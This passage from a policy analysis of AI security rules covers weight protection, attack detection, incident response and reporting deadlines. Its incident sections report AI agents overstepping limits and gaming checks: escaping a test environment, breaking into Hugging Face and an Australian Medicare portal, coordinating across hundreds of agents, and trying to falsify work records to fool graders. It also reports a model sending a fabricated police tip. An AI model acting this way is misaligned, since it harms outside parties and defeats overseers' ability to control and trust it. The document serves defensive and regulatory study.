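Article 15 also applies only to high-risk systems. For the most advanced general-purpose models, the Act requires "adequate" protection, and the EU's Code of Practice of July 2025 partly specifies what that means. Companies that sign the Code must set a security goal that identifies the attackers they intend to withstand. These must include insiders and non-state outside attackers, which is roughly the range covered by RAND's SL3. Signatories must then take the measures listed in an appendix, or others that achieve the same objectives. The listed measures include encrypting the weights, restricting access to people and software that need it, preventing copying to devices the company does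 not manage, and checking the backgrounds of staff with access.

Under the Code, the engineer could not normally put the weights on her own laptop. The company would have to decide whether her work requires access, and would probably give her an interface on a guarded server. If it found another way to prevent theft by insiders, it could use that instead. The Code's main weakness is that a company sets much of its own security goal. The company must consider how capable its models are, but it could still conclude that it does not expect attacks from foreign states.

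NIST is taking a third approach. It already has a large catalogue of security controls for government computer systems, SP 800-53, and is preparing "overlays" that adapt them to AI. NIST's *Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems Concept Paper and Slack Channel* defines an overlay as a fully specified set of controls with supplementary guidance. One control in the catalogue, for example, requires two people to approve certain actions but leaves the organisation to specify which. Under this control, an engineer needs a colleague's approval to copy model weights only if the organisation has listed that action.

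An overlay can fill in such blanks for a whole industry. The SL5 Task Force's draft overlay would require two people to approve operations on weights, one of them a specially vetted custodian. It would also prohibit interactive programming in the enclaves, so an engineer would have to submit a diagnostic program, wait for colleagues to test and sign it, and work from the results.

NIST's own version is at an earlier stage. *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems COSIS* lists five planned uses, including one for AI developers, but by 20 October 2026 NIST had released only a concept paper and an annotated outline on predictive AI. The overlays will be voluntary, and NIST says organisations may use "as many – or as few" of the suggestions as they like.

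Prescriptive rules like the two-person control are easy to verify because an inspector can check the log to see whether two people approved each copy. However, two colleagues may approve everything without reading it, and a list of measures can distract a company from a weakness that the list omits. An outcome-based rule avoids this problem and does not go out of date as quickly, but the company may learn only after a theft that the regulator considered its protection inadequate.

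The Code's approach is the most useful of the three for protecting weights because it names an attacker, lists measures and lets companies substitute equivalents. Engineers get fairly clear requirements, and companies can adopt better technology without waiting for lawmakers. The approach would work better if the regulator used the model's capability to set the minimum level of attacker that companies must defend against, because the public suffers much of the harm when a company prepares for too weak an attacker.

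### The draft European standard

European standards bodies are trying to make Article 15 more precise with a draft standard, prEN 18282, which appears in CEN-CENELEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2026). Under the draft, a provider would first describe how and where its system operates and what needs protection. It would then identify weaknesses and threats, decide which risks matter, choose and test measures, and document the results.

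The draft groups measures against each attack type in Article 15 under five headings: prevent, detect, respond, resolve and control. If a safe has a face-recognition lock, the company might prevent data poisoning by restricting who can add pictures, and detect it by testing the lock with strangers' faces. It could respond to an attack by switching to keys, resolve the problem by removing the false pictures and retraining the model, and control the damage by never relying on the lock alone to protect the safe.

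The draft also covers when in a system's life to test it, what to assume about an attacker's knowledge and how to decide whether a test result is good enough. If a technique is not reasonably attainable, the provider can use another and justify the choice in its technical documentation. This flexibility makes sense in a young field, but its effect will depend largely on how critically assessors read the justifications.

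The draft standard prEN 18282 classes the extraction of a model through its answers as a confidentiality attack, but it leaves conventional security, such as passwords, servers and building access, to other standards. A company that followed only prEN 18282 could therefore have a well-tested model on a server that anyone in the office can access.

The draft went out for comment on 7 May 2026, and CEN's *Artificial intelligence* (2026) lists it as not harmonised. The public in Germany could comment until 15 July, according to DIN's *Artificial intelligence* (2026). The text may still change, and following it does not yet give a provider a presumption of conformity with the Act. The standards bodies must finish it by December 2027 for it to be ready when the first high-risk duties begin.

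### Tested protection without immunity

The draft's introduction states that no provider can eliminate all cybersecurity risks and that the measures do not guarantee protection against every attack. This is realistic, because no known training method makes a model reliably resistant to input attacks. Developers usually try adversarial training, in which they attack their own model, add the successful attacks to the training data with the correct answers, and train it again. A car trained on stop signs with tape on them will cope better with tape, but an attacker can switch to paint, which the training did not cover.

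RAND includes adversarial training at SL2, but its experts were very uncertain about how well many defences specific to AI work.

A regulator can require an AI system to pass a test with a stated method and pass mark, rather than to be immune to attack. For a self-driving car, the rule might list the altered stop signs that the car must recognise and specify whether the tester may examine the model, how many attempts the tester gets and how many mistakes are acceptable. The result would be better evidence about the attacks tested than about others, so the tests would need regular updates.

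Several layers of protection can stop more attacks than any one of them alone. Suppose a filter misses 5% of malicious messages to an e-mail assistant, the model follows 10% of those it receives, and a check on outgoing messages misses 20% of the resulting leaks. If the layers fail independently, one attack in 1,000 succeeds. But an attacker who can send 1,000 different messages has about a 63% chance of at least one success. The real chance may be higher, because a trick that works on the model may also work on a filter built from a similar model.

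The most dependable defences don't require the model to recognise an attack. The company can limit how many messages a stranger may send, keep the assistant away from confidential files, and have a person approve every e-mail to a new address. An attacker may still confuse the model, but can't make it leak payroll records that it has no access to.

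## Detecting intrusions and attacks in preparation

A limit on outgoing data can stretch a theft of model weights from 13 minutes to 12 days, but this helps only if someone notices the theft in that time. Comiter asked for systems that detect when an intruder has reached stored data or models and that recognise when an attacker is still preparing. Developers also need to monitor their own AI agents.

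### Access to stored data and weights

When a company keeps its data and weights in one central place, it can use the intrusion detection that ordinary computer security already relies on. The process has four steps:

1. Logging. The server records which person or program opened, copied or changed each file, from which machine, and how much data left.
2. Comparison. Software checks each event against fixed rules and normal behaviour. An account without permission to read the weights breaks a rule. A researcher who usually runs small tests but starts copying 400 gigabytes at 3 a.m. breaks a pattern.
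3. Alert. The software notifies a member of the security team who is on duty, not a shared mailbox that nobody reads at night.
4. Response. That person suspends the account, cuts the connection, saves the logs and finds out what the intruder took.

An intruder who controls the server may delete its logs, so the company should also store copies on a separate machine. NCSC and CISA advise providers to treat logs as sensitive data and protect them from tampering. They also want providers to give customers high-quality audit logs at no extra charge, which would keep a small business from missing an intrusion because it bought the cheaper subscription.

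Poisoning may leave no suspicious entry in the access log, for example if the attacker altered the data before the company collected it. NCSC and CISA therefore also advise companies to monitor a system's outputs for sudden and gradual changes. A change doesn't prove an attack, since a face-recognition lock might start admitting strangers either because an attacker poisoned it or because the building's lighting changed.

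Intrusions are much harder to detect on a device that an enemy has captured, because the enemy controls what the device reports. Comiter called for new methods to detect intrusions on captured devices.

### Probing through the public interface

An attacker can study a model through its public interface without breaking in. In Comiter's example, a user sends the same image to a content filter a hundred times. The user may be a developer testing new software, or an attacker altering the image until a version gets past the filter. The filter's operator allows all these requests, so the access log shows no unauthorized access.

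The operator has to look at the requests together. It can log the account, time, image and filter's result for each request, and use software to find long runs of similar images. If all hundred copies are identical, the user is probably checking that a program works reliably. If a few pixels change after each refusal and the user stops as soon as one version passes, an attack is more likely. Neither pattern is proof, because a careful tester might also try altered images.

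The alert should go to staff who handle account misuse, since they can look up the customer's history. They might slow the account down, ask the customer about the requests, or make the filter's answers less detailed. The operator could also offer testers a separate, registered interface, which would make a hundred attempts on the live filter more suspicious. Comiter wanted operators to carry out their response plans as soon as they know that someone is preparing an attack, but they can rarely be that certain from a hundred similar images.

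### Sixteen million exchanges with Claude

Attackers can also use the interface for model extraction, training their own model on the answers. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese AI companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of doing this to its model Claude. It said they held more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, violating its terms of service and its ban on commercial access from China. MiniMax held over 13 million of the exchanges.

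Anthropic calls the technique distillation, and developers often use it legitimately to make smaller versions of their own models. A single request in such a campaign can look harmless. Anthropic's example is a prompt that asks Claude to act as an expert data analyst and explain its reasoning. The company became suspicious when tens of thousands of variations of it arrived from hundreds of coordinated accounts, all aimed at the same narrow ability.

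The accounts averaged only about 670 exchanges each, so a limit on each account might not have revealed much. Anthropic instead looked for links between accounts. In DeepSeek's case, it found identical patterns, shared payment methods and coordinated timing. It used internet addresses, request metadata and, in some cases, reports from other firms that had seen the same activity to attribute the campaigns to the three companies.

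The copiers hid their activity by buying access from resellers. One reseller ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the copying with other customers' requests. When Anthropic banned one account, another replaced it. Anthropic did catch MiniMax's campaign while it was still running. When Anthropic released a new Claude model, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

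Anthropic responded by improving its detection software, tightening checks on the types of account the copiers had abused most, and exchanging technical evidence with other developers, cloud companies and authorities. It is also working on ways to make Claude's answers less useful for copying.

Anthropic is describing its own competitors here, and it uses the case to argue for export controls on advanced chips. The account doesn't give the campaigns' starting dates, so outsiders can't tell how long they went unnoticed. Lichtenberg (2026), reporting the accusation in Fortune, placed it in a long debate about where standard industry practice ends and fraud begins. A law requiring developers to detect "model theft" would need to define that boundary, because the same questions could come from someone copying a model or from a university comparing chatbots.

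### A thousand false alarms a day

Attacks are rare among ordinary requests, so even accurate detection software produces mostly false alarms. In a hypothetical example, a chatbot handles a million sessions a day, ten of them malicious, and the software flags 99% of malicious sessions and 0.1% of harmless ones. Each day it would flag about ten malicious sessions and about 1,000 harmless ones.

| Type of session | Number per day | Alerts per day |
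|---|---|---|
| Malicious | 10 | About 10 |
| Harmless | 999,990 | About 1,000 |

Only about one alert in a hundred comes from a real attack. If an analyst needs ten minutes to check each alert, the company needs about 21 analysts working eight hours a day to check them all. A company with only two analysts can check 96 alerts a day. If it picks them at random, it will find about one of the ten attacks, even though its software detects 99% of attacks.

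The company might do better by adjusting the software to flag only 80% of malicious sessions but wrongly flag just 0.01% of harmless ones. It would then get about 108 alerts a day, eight of them real. The same two analysts could check nearly all of these and would find about seven attacks. A law that required a 99% detection rate would prohibit these settings.

If a rule requires "detection" without setting a staffing level or response time, a company could comply by installing software whose alerts nobody reads. Regulators could instead specify how quickly a person must examine a serious alert, including at night and at weekends. The deadline should depend on the threat. An attempt to copy the weights may need a response within minutes, while a campaign to copy a model through millions of exchanges leaves more time.

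### Agents on the developer's own network

A developer can monitor its own agents by logging their commands, tool use, network connections and the reasoning that many models write before they act. Warning signs include an agent contacting a machine unrelated to its task, using a password it was not given, gaining administrator rights or leaving messages for other agents.

Detecting attacks is especially difficult in tests of hacking ability, where the agent is supposed to break into things. An alert about an attempted break-in may mean only that the test is working. The agent's target is a better sign of an attack than its methods, so the developer should list the permitted machines in advance and raise an alarm if the agent contacts any other machine.

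Both security staff and researchers should receive the alert, because security staff may not know what the experiment permits and researchers may not recognise a compromised server. Whoever is on duty needs the authority to stop the run immediately. The developer can then save the logs, cancel any passwords the agents found, and check whether the agents reached outside systems whose owners need a warning.

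### How the attack on Hugging Face came to light

In July 2026, agents running on two OpenAI models escaped from their test environment and broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of whether models can exploit flaws in software, and had switched off some of the models' usual safeguards to measure their full ability. Most of the harmful activity came from a research model that OpenAI never intended to release. The other model was GPT-5.6 Sol, a commercial model.

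The table follows the account that OpenAI gave in its technical report on the incident, together with Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026).

| Date (2026) | What happened | Who noticed, and what they did |
|---|---|---|
| 26 May | In earlier training runs, agents reach the internet without permission | Around this time, an OpenAI team sees some of the activity |
| 27 June | Agents scan OpenAI's research network | A monitoring tool raises an alert. Staff trace it to ExploitGym and advise that the test need not stop |
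| 4–5 July | An internal software server fails under the agents' activity | After a second alert, staff find that the server is compromised and rebuild it. Cyber tests resume on 7 July |
| 8 July | Agents reach the internet again | OpenAI does not yet connect this with an attack |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face | Hugging Face detects the intrusion early that week |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the attack | It does not know whose model is responsible |
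| 19 July | Agents compromise more of OpenAI's own systems | An alert leads OpenAI to investigate |
| 20 July | OpenAI finds Hugging Face passwords among the agents' files | OpenAI contacts Hugging Face, and the two companies make the connection |

Hugging Face, the victim, was the first to notice the intrusion. It uses a language model to sort its security alerts, and a combination of signals revealed the attack. Its staff then used AI to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events in hours, which it said would usually take days. The attackers had spread through its systems over a weekend, and Hugging Face afterwards changed its alerts so that serious ones reach staff within minutes on any day of the week.

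OpenAI identified itself as the source nine days after the break-in began, and partly by luck. The alert on 19 July concerned the agents' activity inside OpenAI, which was not part of the attack on Hugging Face. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, points out that OpenAI discovered it was responsible when it asked Hugging Face to cancel the stolen passwords and learned that they had already been cancelled. Hugging Face's investigation had also turned up the name of an OpenAI server. OpenAI had asked Hugging Face on 17 July, as a customer, whether the attack affected its data, but the companies took another three days to connect their investigations.

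### What the investigations found about monitoring

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concluded from the technical report that OpenAI had missed several warning signs or failed to act on them. The clearest example is an alert on 27 June, two weeks before the break-in. Staff correctly traced it to agents that were using an internal server to exchange messages and reach other parts of the network, so more logging would not have corrected their decision to let the test continue. The leaders responsible for incident response did not learn how significant the messages were.

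OpenAI accepts that, in hindsight, it could have responded sooner to some early signals. It has since extended its monitoring of models' written reasoning to more of its training and testing. It aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of a worrying finding, and the most serious alerts reach someone on duty at any hour. If staff cannot establish within another 30 minutes that such an alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

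Pausing by default reverses the decision of 27 June, when staff let the test continue because they saw no need to stop it. It will interrupt some harmless experiments, but a few lost hours do much less harm than an attack on another company. A pause would probably have come in time in July, since the agents were on the internet for about three days before they broke into Hugging Face. An agent that could break in within ten minutes would require an automatic stop, and OpenAI says it is building one for cases where staff do not respond.

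OpenAI also claims that its present monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. This is plausible, but the company already knew what to look for when it made the assessment, and no outsider has confirmed it. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, worked with Redwood Research on a report about the agents, and three of their researchers spent six days at OpenAI. The report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), did not cover OpenAI's own investigation or its planned improvements.

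Their findings do show how much a monitoring system would have to handle. About 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of the agents joined the attack. The researchers received around 1,300 records of individual agents' work, which were so long that they had to leave much of the reading to AI tools they describe as often unreliable. Since the researchers could not read everything even afterwards, staff could not have read it as it happened. A developer therefore has to rely on software to choose what people see, which brings back the problem of false alarms.

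The agents also tried to falsify the records of their own work, because they expected the test's scoring software to check how they had found their answers. METR found that they had succeeded in about 7% of the records it evaluated, always on a small scale. But OpenAI says that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs that its graders or monitors ultimately see. These statements may refer to different sets of records. A developer should record network connections on equipment that the agents cannot reach, and compare those records with the agents' own.

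Monitoring could also concentrate on the riskiest runs. Of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any model, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed in their messages. OpenAI also found that agents were more likely to misbehave the longer they worked. An agent that has spent hours on a task no model has solved therefore deserves closer attention than one that finishes in five minutes.

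The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, saw the published reports as evidence that ordinary security had failed. *EFF to Lawmakers* (Hoffman-Andrews, Noble and Daly, 2026) argues that established practices such as stronger isolation and monitoring could have prevented the incident or reduced its effects. OpenAI had two alerts before the break-in, which supports the argument about monitoring. The argument about isolation is weaker because the flaw that let the agents out was unknown at the time.

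### What the rules require

Articles 12 and 19 of the EU's AI Act, which do not apply yet, set logging rules for high-risk systems. Article 12 requires these systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime, to help people identify risks and monitor the system after its sale. Article 19 requires providers to keep the logs they control for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless another law provides otherwise.

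The two articles ensure that investigators will have records to examine after an attack, but they set no deadline for reviewing those records. They also would not have covered OpenAI's research model, which was not a high-risk system on the European market.

The UK government's voluntary Code requires operators to log what the system and its users do, but only recommends that they analyse the logs for security breaches and unexpected behaviour. An operator could therefore meet the requirement without checking the logs until something goes wrong.

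The EU's Code of Practice lists intrusion-detection tools among its security measures for the most advanced general-purpose models, along with a team to monitor alerts and handle breaches. This comes closer to what a developer needs because it includes people as well as software, but the company decides the size of the team and the exact response time.

For attacks through the model's interface, NCSC and CISA advise providers to log prompts and other inputs, look for inputs designed to mislead the model, and add interface controls that detect attempts to extract confidential information.

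On 27 June, OpenAI had logs, a monitoring tool and staff who investigated the alert, so it could have claimed to satisfy a general duty to monitor. A stricter rule could require a developer to pause a test whenever its agents leave the permitted machines, and to resume only after a named senior person approves in writing. Under such a rule, someone with authority over the whole test would have had to decide whether to resume it after the June alert.

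### Logs and privacy

People tell chatbots about their illnesses, their marriages and their employers' secrets. A company that stores these conversations to detect attacks creates a collection that attackers would want to steal and its own staff could misuse. NCSC and CISA want providers to log inputs "in line with privacy and data protection requirements", but they do not explain what to do when logging conflicts with those requirements.

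One reply is that a company can often detect an attack without reading anyone's messages. Anthropic relied heavily on payment methods, timing and internet addresses, though it also examined what the prompts asked for. Such technical information needs protection too, because it was enough on its own for Anthropic to trace some accounts to specific researchers at DeepSeek.

A company can also have software screen every conversation and let staff read only those it flags. In the illustration above, staff would see only about one session in a thousand, but 99% of the sessions they read, about 1,000 a day, would still belong to innocent people. Better detection therefore helps privacy as well as security, because with fewer false alarms, staff read fewer innocent people's conversations.

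Companies can delete the text of conversations after a few weeks and keep only basic records, such as times and account numbers, for longer. This limits the damage from a leak, but an investigator who discovers a slow attack after three months may be unable to find out what the attacker asked. A reasonable compromise is to keep the text of flagged sessions until the investigation ends and delete the rest early, where the law allows it.

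Hugging Face first tried to analyse the logs of an attack with commercial AI models, but their safeguards blocked the requests because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. It switched to an openly available model on its own machines, which also kept the attackers' data and the stolen passwords inside the company. It now advises others to have such a model ready before an attack.

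The privacy objection is much weaker for agents in a developer's own tests, which usually involve no customer conversations. Some test data may contain personal information, and employees who use agents for their daily work also have privacy interests. But a regulator could require complete logs of tests like ExploitGym with little loss of privacy for the public.

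## Response plans and incident reporting

A response plan settles questions in advance, such as who is allowed to switch an AI system off when monitoring software raises an alarm. Comiter made these plans the core of his mitigation stage, and the UK government's voluntary Code requires developers and operators to write, test and maintain them.

### What a plan contains

Take the insurer that uses AI to estimate repair costs from photographs of damaged cars. Its plan might look like this:

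| Part of the plan | The insurer's answer |
|---|---|
| Likely attacks | Customers edit photographs; a garage submits inflated bills to poison the training data |
| Triggers | Average payments to one garage rise by 20% in a week, or an assessor finds an edited photograph in a paid claim |
| Decision-makers | The head of claims, or the duty manager at night; either can act alone |
| Fallback | Assessors review claims by hand, or the insurer returns to an earlier version of the model |
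| Shutdown | The duty manager can stop all automatic payments with a control the model cannot reach |
| Recovery | Staff remove the false bills, retrain the model, test it on claims they have already checked and restart with a lower payment limit |
| Rehearsal | Two drills a year, one of them at night |

The fallback needs the most thought. Suppose the insurer receives 2,000 claims a day and an assessor can review 40. Replacing the model would take 50 assessors. If the insurer has kept only 20, they can review 800 claims a day, and the backlog grows by 1,200. The plan must therefore set the order in which assessors review claims. Returning to an earlier model is faster, but it works only if the insurer trained that version before the garage sent its false bills. It may not help at all against edited photographs, because edits that cause errors in one version often cause them in another.

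An AI agent can be harder to shut down than a payment system. Participants in NIST's May 2026 workshop said that disconnecting one machine may not stop an agent that is using several tools and connected services, according to ExecutiveGov. They wanted companies to contain agents by withdrawing the agents' permissions and credentials. *Securing AI testing environments*, official Australian guidance from November 2026, recommends credentials that expire quickly and that staff can revoke, and tells organisations to test their emergency shutdown procedures.

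Japan AISI, the country's AI Safety Institute, warns that ordinary response methods are inadequate for systems whose reasoning nobody can observe. A company that can't tell how far an incident has spread may shut down everything, which for a hospital or a bank could do more harm than the attack. The plan should therefore include partial measures, such as removing an agent's access to e-mail while leaving the rest running.

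A company's response plan is not enough if the company can no longer stop the system. In *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025) define loss of control as human oversight failing to adequately constrain an autonomous, general-purpose AI. They see a need for comprehensive emergency protocols. A company should at least specify in its plan when it will call the government.

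Drills reveal mistakes that are hard to see in a written plan, such as relying on the only employee who knows how to revoke the credentials when that person is away. SecurityWeek reported that CISA held its first exercise for AI incidents with more than 50 experts from government and industry, partly to assess participants' response procedures.

### The ten American practices

NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) applies this kind of planning to agents in training and testing. Johnson (2026), in *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems*, calls it the federal government's most detailed cybersecurity guidance on securing isolated test environments. The guidance covers both incidents and near-misses, which it defines as events that did not become incidents but presented "a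 reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of doing so".

The ten practices, with details of the last eight from National Law Review, are:

1. Technical controls. Developers give agents only the access their task needs, use machines once where possible, and limit network connections to an approved list. They watch especially for ways an agent could copy model weights or run a model unobserved.
2. Organisational readiness. The company defines and scores incidents, runs drills, works with external auditors and opens a channel for reports from outsiders.
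3. Monitoring. Staff and software watch the model, the software around it, the host machine and the network. They also plant "canaries", decoys that reveal when an agent has left its permitted area.
4. Protection of the monitors. Agents must have no access to monitoring processes or logs, and developers should treat an agent's output as a possible attack on the monitor that reads it.
5. Evidence. The company preserves weights, environments and logs, including actions that its controls rejected. People verify the key facts, and a model from a different family cross-checks them.
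6. Shutdown. Software automatically stops the affected agents and pauses similar ones. Staff cancel any credentials the agents obtained and remove hidden routes back in.
7. Recovery. The company rebuilds from verified copies and checks that its controls work before it restarts.
8. Affected parties. It notifies everyone whose systems the agent compromised, including those the agent only passed through.
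9. Government. It meets its legal reporting duties, then voluntarily shares further information about incidents and near-misses with NIST and the NSA.
10. The public. It publishes details where appropriate, as early as feasible, according to The Vanguard USA.

The first practice includes giving agents clear written instructions about the limits of their task. The Australian guidance warns against relying only on prompts or a model's built-in safeguards. The two are compatible because the American agencies also list network limits and shutdown mechanisms.

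Preserving evidence matters more for AI systems than for ordinary software. An investigator can often reproduce a software fault by running the program again, but an AI system may behave differently under similar conditions. If the company has deleted the original logs, it may never find out what happened.

For recovery, the agencies suggest replaying the incident to see whether the new controls would have caught it. They also ask for "training-safe recovery", which means choosing a response that neither reinforces the bad behaviour nor makes it harder to detect next time. During training, developers adjust a model according to how its behaviour scores. If a monitor catches an agent breaking into a server and the developer penalises the run, the model may learn to evade the monitor instead of learning not to break into servers.

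The definition of an incident covers unauthorised payments, physical actions and messages as well as hacking. TechRadar reports that one of Anthropic's models sent a fabricated tip to the Philadelphia police on 18 July 2026, and that the message went undetected for 72 days. A rule limited to computer intrusions might not have covered it.

The practices have gaps too. In the TechRadar article, the Mitiga co-founder objects that the layers to monitor omit identity, meaning the accounts and access tokens through which a deployed agent acts. Identity records are valuable because another company's system often creates them, out of the agent's reach. The agencies also leave a common severity score to future work, so for now each company decides what is serious, and two companies could treat the same event differently.

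NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) lists clearer responsibilities for developers, deployers and users among the areas for future work.

### The map of shared vulnerabilities

The record of shared data and models that Comiter wanted can be a dependency graph. The graph has a point for each data set, model or piece of software, and an arrow from each point to everything that depends on it.

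Suppose a company uses data set D to train models A and B. It then adapts B into model C. Model C and another model, E, both use software library L. The map has five arrows:

- D → A
- D → B
- B → C
- L → C
- L → E

To find the suspect systems, staff start at the compromised item and mark everything its arrows point to. They repeat this from each newly marked item until they find nothing new. From D they reach A and B, and from B they reach C. From L they reach C and E, where the arrows stop.

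| What went wrong | Suspect systems | Systems the map clears |
|---|---|---|
| Someone poisoned D | A, B and C | E |
| Someone tampered with L | C and E | A and B |
| C misbehaves for an unknown reason | All four models, until staff find the cause | None |

In the last case, staff first follow the arrows backwards from C to B, D and L. If they find that D is poisoned, they check A next, and if they find the fault in L, they check E.

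These arrows apply to tampering but not to theft. Altering C does not affect B, but a thief who copies C can use it to design input attacks on both models, because C closely resembles B. After a theft, the company should therefore also check related models, including the one the stolen model came from.

Training dates can shorten the list of suspect models. If someone altered dataset D on 10 March, the company can rule out a version of model A trained in February, but not a version of model B trained in April. A company that doesn't record when it trained each model, and on which version of the data, has to treat both as suspect.

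The map should also show permissions. If library L can write to the server that stores B, an attacker who controls L could alter B, even though B doesn't use it. A supply-chain attack reported in October 2026 shows the danger. According to Microsoft, the attacker used an AI agent framework and reached customers' cloud systems through compromised application identities at a supplier, ConnectWise. Gen Temizer Erdogan Girgin's *Two-Minute Recap IT Law Matters Around The Globe* (2026) reports that the Australian Signals Directorate responded by advising organisations to review suppliers' access and remove integrations they did not need.

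For each item, the company therefore needs to record the version, the date, the hash, the items it came from, the machines it runs on and the accounts it can use. NIST's workshop report also stressed detailed records of models, data sources, agents, identities and outside dependencies. Indian draft guidelines would require telecom operators to keep an inventory of their AI systems, which would at least identify the systems to be mapped.

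Even a company that keeps careful records may not know how models from outside suppliers are related. Suppliers of A and E, for example, could be two different firms that adapted the same free model from the internet. If that model contains a backdoor, both A and E may have it, but the company's map would show no connection between them. The suppliers may treat their models' origins as a trade secret, or may not know them.

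A contract can reduce this problem without revealing the secret. The supplier keeps its own map of what its models depend on and promises to tell customers within, say, two days if any part of their model's supply chain is compromised. This works only if the supplier's own suppliers make the same promise. Nobody makes that promise for a model that anyone can download for free, so a company should treat models of unknown origin as suspect whenever a widely used component fails.

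### Reporting deadlines

Companies also have to report some incidents externally. *Why Report Cyber Incidents Anyway?* (Healey, 2026) argues that policymakers should tie reporting rules to the public purposes they serve. The purpose greatly affects how soon a report should be due. A warning to other possible victims is most useful within hours, even if many facts are missing. A regulator that wants to learn why controls failed needs a complete account, which may take months.

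The main rules for AI differ in both triggers and deadlines:

| Rule | What triggers the duty | Deadline | Recipient |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | A "critical safety incident", such as a theft of weights or a loss of control that causes death or injury | 15 days after discovery; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Office of Emergency Services; for the 24-hour report, an appropriate authority such as the police |
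| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | A critical safety incident | 72 hours | An office in the Department of Financial Services |
| EU AI Act, Article 73 (high-risk systems) | A serious incident, such as death, serious damage to property or disruption of critical infrastructure | 15 days after awareness at the latest; 10 days for a death; 2 days for critical infrastructure or a widespread infringement | Market surveillance authority where the incident occurred |
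| EU AI Act, Article 55 (models with systemic risk) | A serious incident | "Without undue delay" | AI Office and, as appropriate, national authorities |
| EU Code of Practice | A model's involvement in a serious incident | 2 days for critical infrastructure; 5 days for a serious cybersecurity breach; 10 days for a death; 15 days for other serious harm | AI Office and, as appropriate, national authorities |
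| Cyber Resilience Act, Article 14 | An actively exploited vulnerability in a product, or a severe incident affecting its security | Early warning in 24 hours; fuller notice in 72 hours; final report later | National incident-response team and ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency |

California's reporting requirement covers the theft of model weights only narrowly. If a foreign state copies a frontier model's weights and nobody is hurt, the developer generally has no critical safety incident to report, even though the thief could use the model for years. The EU's Code of Practice treats the theft of weights as a serious cybersecurity breach, with an initial report due within five days.

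The Cyber Resilience Act best balances speed and accuracy in reporting, because it lets a manufacturer send a short warning first and explain later. The final report is due 14 days after a fix becomes available for an exploited vulnerability, or a month after the 72-hour notice for a severe incident. The Code of Practice also calls for updates and a final report after the initial one.

A company may have to report the same incident several times. In October 2026, the Council of the EU proposed an entry point in each member state for incident reports under several EU laws, replacing an earlier plan for one EU-wide portal. Negotiations with the European Parliament had not yet started.

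The United States has a broader federal law on cyber incidents, but it doesn't yet require anyone to report them. The Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022 would require covered organisations to report substantial incidents within 72 hours of reasonably believing that one had occurred, and ransom payments within 24 hours. MeriTalk's *CISA Updates Cyber Incident Reporting Form as CIRCIA Rule Awaits White House* (2026) reported that the rule needed to put these requirements into effect was still under review on 11 November. A Senate bill would require large AI suppliers to the Pentagon to report security incidents within 72 hours. South Korea has required certain online service providers to report cyber incidents within 24 hours since 1 October 2026.

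### The Medicare portal

On 18 June 2026, an OpenAI agent gained access to an Australian government health website that included a portal for Medicare statistics. OpenAI discovered this in August and told the government on 10 September, 84 days after the access. The government called the incident unacceptable and the disclosure inadequate.

The deadlines in the table all run from when the company discovers the incident or becomes aware of it, not from the access itself, so the exact day in August matters. The next table applies the main time limits to the earliest and latest possible days, without yet considering whether each law would have applied.

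| Time limit | Report due if discovered on 1 August | Report due if discovered on 31 August | Was 10 September in time? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 hours (Cyber Resilience Act) | 2 August | 1 September | No |
| 72 hours (RAISE Act) | 4 August | 3 September | No |
| 5 days (Code of Practice, cybersecurity breach) | 6 August | 5 September | No |
| 15 days (SB 53) | 16 August | 15 September | Only if discovered on or after 26 August |

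OpenAI would therefore have missed the three shorter limits whatever the exact date. But most of these clocks would never have started:

- Under SB 53, access to a statistics portal that injures nobody is probably not a critical safety incident. It might be one if the agent had deceived OpenAI to evade its controls in a way that materially increased catastrophic risk.
- The RAISE Act was not yet in force.
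- Article 73 covers high-risk systems, and its rules for them do not apply yet.
- The Cyber Resilience Act's reporting duties began on 11 September, one day after OpenAI told the government. They also concern the security of a manufacturer's own products.

The Code of Practice, which OpenAI has signed, is the most likely of these rules to apply. Its reporting deadline would have run from when OpenAI became aware that its model was involved. Lawyers could dispute whether the breach was serious enough to report, and whether the duty covers a model that enters a computer in Australia while still in training. If the Code did apply, OpenAI would have had to report to the AI Office in Brussels, but none of these rules would have required it to tell the Australian government.

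A reporting deadline that runs from discovery also gives companies little reason to look for incidents. OpenAI took more than a month to discover the access, and Google took roughly four months to confirm a breach by its Gemini model in May, according to TechRadar. Legislators could require companies to review the network logs of every risky training run within seven days, and count the reporting deadline from when that review should have found the problem. With a 72-hour limit after the review, OpenAI would have had to report by 28 June, 74 days earlier than it did.

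Delay can also destroy evidence. If a website's owner deletes access logs after 90 days, a warning on day 84 leaves six days to save them. If the owner keeps logs for less time, there could be nothing left to examine after 30 days.

A cross-agency rapid review of the incident, led by the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet, made 18 recommendations. The government released them on 10 November, the day it announced its plan for mandatory protections. Piper Alderman highlights these:

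- consider mandatory AI safety reporting with time limits, covering misaligned behaviour as well as cyber incidents caused by agents
- explore protections for companies that report incidents, near-misses and vulnerabilities
- consider changing the criminal law for cases of serious misconduct.

The government accepted the recommendations and says it has started work on them. If reportable incidents included misaligned behaviour, a company would have to report that its agent had exceeded its limits even if nobody was hurt, which would fill the gap the Medicare case exposed. The proposed law would require companies to notify the government "rapidly", but the government has not said how many hours or days that means.

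### Does reporting discourage candour?

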